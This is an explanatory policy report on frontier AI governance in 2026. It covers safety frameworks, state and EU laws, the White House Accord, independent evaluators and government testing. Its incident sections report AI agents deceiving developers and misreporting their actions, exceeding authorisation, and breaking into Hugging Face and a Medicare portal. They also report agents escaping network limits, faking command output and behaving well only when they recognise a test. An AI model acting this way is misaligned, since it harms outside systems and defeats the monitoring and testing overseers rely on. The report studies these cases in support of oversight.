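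In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in the cybersecurity category. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

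The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has an exploratory threshold for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that the model could undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically, which works only as long as models write their plans down. Google DeepMind also promises a safety review before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research.

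Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, only if they justify going ahead largely by the risks that competitors already impose.

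The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies' safety work. Its *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies graded got better than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan to keep control of much more capable AI. The grades predate Anthropic's current policy and the incidents of 2026, but the current documents would probably not change the existential safety grades much, since none contains a proven method for controlling superintelligence.

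### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its reason was essentially that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* also quotes the company's complaint that governments now care more about competitiveness than safety.

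Two conditional promises took its place. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that appear to be helping to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay development if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

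In the earlier example of two racing firms, moderate liability made caution worthwhile only for a firm that expected its rival to be careful too. Anthropic's second promise is meant to address that situation. But the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Neither condition covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

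Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making later agreements between companies and governments harder. This seems right even if Anthropic is also right about pausing alone. Rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes hard to keep.

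The conditions may soon be tested. METR's plausible range for the recent speedup at Anthropic includes a doubling. Anthropic has since activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause for reasons it doesn't list, and to end such a pause.

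### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not go ahead with its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. They also found that Astra went beyond what users had authorised. It would carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Astra had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between an agent pushing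 through obstacles and staying within its limits.

Jain explained the decision to the press, but published accounts attribute it to OpenAI as a company. Under the company's usual procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the leadership would have decided. The thresholds in the 2025 framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so they don't set a limit on deception. Jain said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but nobody outside the company could look up that standard and apply it to the results.

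Outsiders had some related evidence from AISI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found that model more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This makes a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra plausible, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's internal findings. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but not when they shelve one. The public therefore learns least about the models that fail, although their developers may still study or use them internally.

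The decision is still good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons. It came the day before a White House meeting on AI safety and a developer conference, so OpenAI also had reasons to appear careful. The next day Sam Altman said the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short.

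### What the law requires

Four laws now turn parts of this practice into duties.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadlines | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
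| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus independent audits | An audit every year from 2028 | Civil penalties | Start of 2027 |
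| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce severe risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Under the Code, first reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

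The New York details come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

SB 53 has the clearest rule on misaligned models used inside a company. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with reasons.

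The EU's act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the act, also agree to assess risks during development. Mowshowitz reports in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to signing the code in 2025, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act.

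For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's largest fine would be $600 million, while New York's largest fine for a first violation would be $1 million. A $1 million fine won't decide whether a company releases a major product, so the state laws depend more on embarrassment and on how investors, journalists and plaintiffs use what companies disclose.

Disclosures need to be informative. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal for a federal version of the state laws, the developer would write the framework, write the report and choose what to withhold as secret. The proposed annual audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. Khan suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy. Anthropic has a similar internal check, in which at least 200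 employees see the full risk report and can object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

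Suppose OpenAI had recognised the breach on June 30. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 3, the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches by July 5, and California's 15-day limit by July 15. Even the latest of these deadlines is more than six weeks before September. In that time, Medicare's staff could have closed the gap and looked for stolen data.

But the breach would probably not have been a reportable incident under California's law. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a health portal and does little damage might meet neither condition. Even if it met one, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency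 Services, and would help Australia only if that office passed it on.

The 72-hour deadline also starts only once the company knows what has happened, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The rule does little to shorten that delay unless developers must also monitor their agents. Monitoring makes a quick report feasible. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later and disclosed the incident on September 25.

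A duty to report every incident would fail because no state office could read them all. Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them in September, according to an Axios report cited in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Lawmakers have to choose which incidents matter, and that can take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported. A simple rule might be to tell both the regulator and the system's owner whenever an agent enters somebody else's system without permission. This rule would have covered the Medicare breach.

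### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator or auditor does. According to a New York Times report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company ignored them. If someone had taken those concerns to a regulator, the state might have intervened before the attack.

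SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about company work that they reasonably believe poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law, which concerns suspected violations of law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

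Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected violations anonymously to more than one person, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The company also promises that no contract will stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. These protections are broader than California's in some ways, since they cover all staff and violations of a voluntary policy. But an employee who suffers retaliation needs a court or regulator to enforce them, and a company policy alone may not give the employee access to either.

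Some employees object to AI development itself rather than to a particular violation. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September 2026 and said that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Whistleblower law protects a person who says this but does not require any authority to act on it.

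### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that every company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
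2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls independently.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The internal checks address a real failure. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a team responsible for finding where monitors were switched off might have noticed. However, the auditors' findings would go only to the board. The accord doesn't require signatories to publish them or tell a government. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding", but there is no penalty for a company that ignores it entirely.

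The accord's defenders see it as a useful first step. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line in the accord that allows its steps to be made law later. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) finds it positive in many ways, but with open questions. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that security laws already punish companies that neglect the problem. A voluntary accord was also quick to make, while a statute might have taken years and set requirements that were soon out of date.

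Critics reply that existing law mostly acts once the damage is done. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment compares the accord with the committee's agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, but the only thing they wrote that they "will" do is meet regularly about standards.

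That reading is a little too harsh, because a later sentence reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that advertised its commitment and then hired no auditor might face a claim of deception from the FTC or a state attorney general, as happened to OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT. But the promise is hard to break because the accord doesn't define an independent auditor or specify how often one should visit. A company might satisfy it by hiring a friendly consultant with a short checklist. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. That would also address the main weakness of the board committee, which is that its members answer to the shareholders who profit from a fast release.

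### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023, before the accord, the Biden administration obtained more detailed voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded" (Tech Brew, 2023).

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had joined by then on what each had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have protected their models but disclosed nothing for security reasons. Without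 a duty to report, outsiders can learn little about whether companies keep such a pledge.

Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported in 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that others lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are the more serious fault, since a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Its policy now provides for an outside review, roughly every year, of whether the company followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

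Companies seem to stick to small procedural promises fairly well, and they sometimes admit when they miss one. The promise to stop was the one that could have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and the company dropped it when it thought it might have to stop alone.

### Congress and the states

Congress hasn't passed a disclosure law for frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Duball reports that by late September Congress was at an impasse, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the House's earlier proposals "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Johnson prefers voluntary commitments.

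Federal attempts to override state AI laws haven't removed the ones in the table either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

OpenAI proposes a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. Companies would have one set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would get the same protection. The proposal would also require government evaluation before release.

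Khan's main objection is that overriding state laws first would end SB 53 years before its federal replacement worked. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but nobody has yet agreed how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and there are few qualified auditors. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in force until the federal agency has a working version of it. Companies would then face several sets of rules for longer, but this would give them a reason to help the agency finish.

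## Independent evaluators and government testing

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. A developer picks the tests, runs them and writes the report, usually while preparing to sell the model. An outside assessor can repeat those tests, try others and tell the public whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. The White House Accord recommends outside assessment, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Their effect will depend on what the assessors are allowed to see and who controls what they publish.

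### What an assessor needs

An unskilled assessor can do harm, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. Testing for misalignment also takes people who can read very long records of what AI agents did and work out why. Few people outside AI companies have much practice at this.

Money and access can both compromise an assessor's independence. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It can afford this policy because of its other funding, and METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it can't carry out assessments unless developers give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

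An assessor with an ordinary customer account can test a product but not the model behind its filters. Judging misalignment takes much more, including unfiltered versions of the model, its written reasoning, records of past incidents and conversations with staff. Developers usually give outsiders less than this and little time to work. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word. Developers have reason to be cautious because a careless assessor could leak valuable secrets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

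Freedom to publish is the hardest condition to negotiate. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but an AI company's trade secrets can include facts that outsiders need to judge how dangerous a model is.

The developer and the assessor first agree on the scope of an assessment, including its questions, the period it covers and the assessor's access. The developer then supplies documents, data and sometimes models. The assessor studies these, runs tests and asks for anything missing. Before publication, the developer reads a draft, points out mistakes and asks for redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR also checked what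 Anthropic had removed from the public version and found the removals justified on balance. A developer can influence the result at any of these stages, for instance by keeping an awkward question out of the scope.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write them. A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

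Suppose a developer wants to run thousands of agents on hacking exercises and claims that they won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer might argue that the agents can't leave their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they work, and cite a security team that tried to break out and failed. It might also argue that a monitor would stop any agent that did get out, and cite a drill in which the monitor caught planted misbehaviour.

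If a sandbox and a monitor each fail in 1 run out of 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 run out of 10,000. But if a single fault can disable both, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. A good reviewer would therefore look for such a fault, for example an agent gaining control of the machines that run both.

Neither part of this argument would have held in July 2026. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they all installed software through one shared repository. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the repository was not designed to keep users from communicating. OpenAI also was not running its monitors on the test. A written safety case might not have uncovered the problem with the repository, but it would have required evidence that the agents were isolated, and someone would probably have asked about the monitors.

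Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to published safety cases for frontier models. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an appendix on the differences.

A review like this tests the company's own argument. It can expose weak evidence but is less likely to find a danger the company never considered. To find such dangers, the assessor has to build its own account of the risk, which takes longer and requires more access.

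### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, study the agents' behaviour. On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether the agents hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

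The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for preventing another one. Wijk and colleagues could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's remedies would work. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published and did not check its claims.

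OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The extra time changed their understanding of the attack. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects.

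Nobody could read all of this material in six days, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators used AI for much of the reading, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, but describe it as often unreliable. One automated search found 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of a command, but missed several others, including some by the agent that had started the message board. Much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

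OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text, but they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stand by their findings but explain in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A contract that guaranteed complete editorial freedom would not have removed that worry, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next.

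The day before the agreement, METR had published a much more ambitious plan for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address its causes. They would run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR says this could take weeks or months.

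A narrower inquiry is faster. Wijk and colleagues published on August 26, about six weeks after the attack, and the public learned far more than it would have from OpenAI alone. Later work has covered some of what they had to leave out. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

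### Six people inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer. Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026 and said they should publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

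The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. But staff may say less about a problem if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't easily tell whether its practices are unusually bad. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

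On October 15 Anthropic announced terms closer to what the evaluators wanted. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

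| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three | Six |
| Time | Six days over three visits, July and August 2026 | Continuing since October 2026 |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Access | Interviews, and data that OpenAI supplied on request | Internal systems |
| Off limits | The main model, the causes in training, the safeguards | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
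| Company's control over publication | Could redact any non-public information about the incident | No veto, but may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |

Even narrow redactions can remove important information, such as most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Keeping the model's architecture secret could also matter, for example if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the usual ways of monitoring it less effective.

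METR also gets better terms than other evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, because someone who works in the building can notice a problem nobody thought to include in a written scope and follow it up over several months.

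But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no such powers, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little except say so publicly. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed.

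METR can warn the public directly, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings secret. Examiners' legal powers also don't guarantee good supervision. US supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time. The ideal evaluator would have both the examiner's powers and METR's right to publish, but nobody has created one yet.

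### What a clean test record can show

Even an assessor with full access can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 tests of a certain kind. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003. The assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

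If customers then run the model a million times, up to 300 failures would be consistent with the test results. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The assessor would need about 3 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure per million runs.

Three hundred failures are tolerable if they are rude answers, but not if they are break-ins. The July experiments at OpenAI involved tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a group of 20,000 agents would produce about six failures, and one can be enough if other agents copy it. A single agent started the main message board behind the attack on Hugging Face. Tests on isolated agents are a poor measure of the danger of copying, because the calculation treats each run as independent.

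It also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, undermines this assumption.

### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic documented that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes recognised when it was being tested. When an automated tester tried to get the model to agree with the tester's political views, the model replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was happening. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out the tester or refused to answer in about 13 percent of cases, much more often than earlier models did. The model also tended to behave unusually well when it recognised a test.

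A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers also looked inside the network. They found features that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and these had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

Anthropic suggested that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is the cause, the test results still mislead the assessor. With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so its good results did not come entirely from recognising tests. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

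The effect on the earlier calculation depends on how many tests the model recognises, if it always behaves well in those tests. If it recognises 13 percent of them, 8,700 of the 10,000 tests still provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises slightly, to 3.4 in 10,000. If it recognises 99 percent, only 100 useful tests remain, and the limit is about 3 in 100. If it recognises them all, the assessor learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and running more tests that it recognises would not help.

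In practice the assessor doesn't know what share of the tests a model recognises, and those tests may well be the most important ones. A test of whether a model will sabotage its overseers has to give it a chance to do so, and these scenarios often look contrived. Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed more realistic tests. METR judged the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests of its alignment, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

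Evaluators can also study records of ordinary work, which avoids having to convince the model that a staged situation is real. This is probably the best argument for embedding evaluators inside the company, where they can look at what agents did on real projects. Evaluators still need to be able to follow what agents do, and the UK's AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

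### Government testers in Britain and the United States

A government institute doesn't need developers' money and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. AISI has tested models from several leading companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI's own tests can also go wrong. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

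Irregular, a private testing company, had a similar problem. It misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model reached the internet and broke into another company's service. If governments require more tests of dangerous abilities, they will also need security rules for the testers.

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal to establish CAISI by law. Without such a law, a later secretary could presumably close it.

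President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shifted the main role in reviewing new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of compulsory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

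The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the process a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer has a point, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model later that month. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt, which would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained the same day about opaque standards and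 unpredictable oversight, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But a developer can't plan for a threshold it hasn't seen, and voters can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. The government could publish the procedure and the general criteria while keeping the test questions secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could itself become a target for attackers.

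For misalignment, the order's main weakness is that it concerns cyber capabilities. The NSA could measure very accurately how well a model breaks into computers without learning whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. Timing is also a problem, because officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers also need better monitoring and more openness about the models they use internally. For example, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began to take shape. But Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents' activity in the attack, and an unreleased model did most of the rest.

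### The attempt to make review compulsory

Warner has been trying to replace this voluntary system with a compulsory one. In July he announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced models through a secure testing environment before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains, the government would get access to the models but no power to approve or block them. The NSA's director would send the developer guidance on any threats, but the developer could ignore it and release the model anyway.

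On September 29, the day of the White House Accord, Warner tried to get the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and nobody knows whether a majority would have supported it. Warner said he would keep pushing for it.

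Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). These powers would be much closer to a bank regulator's. The negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. But the talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

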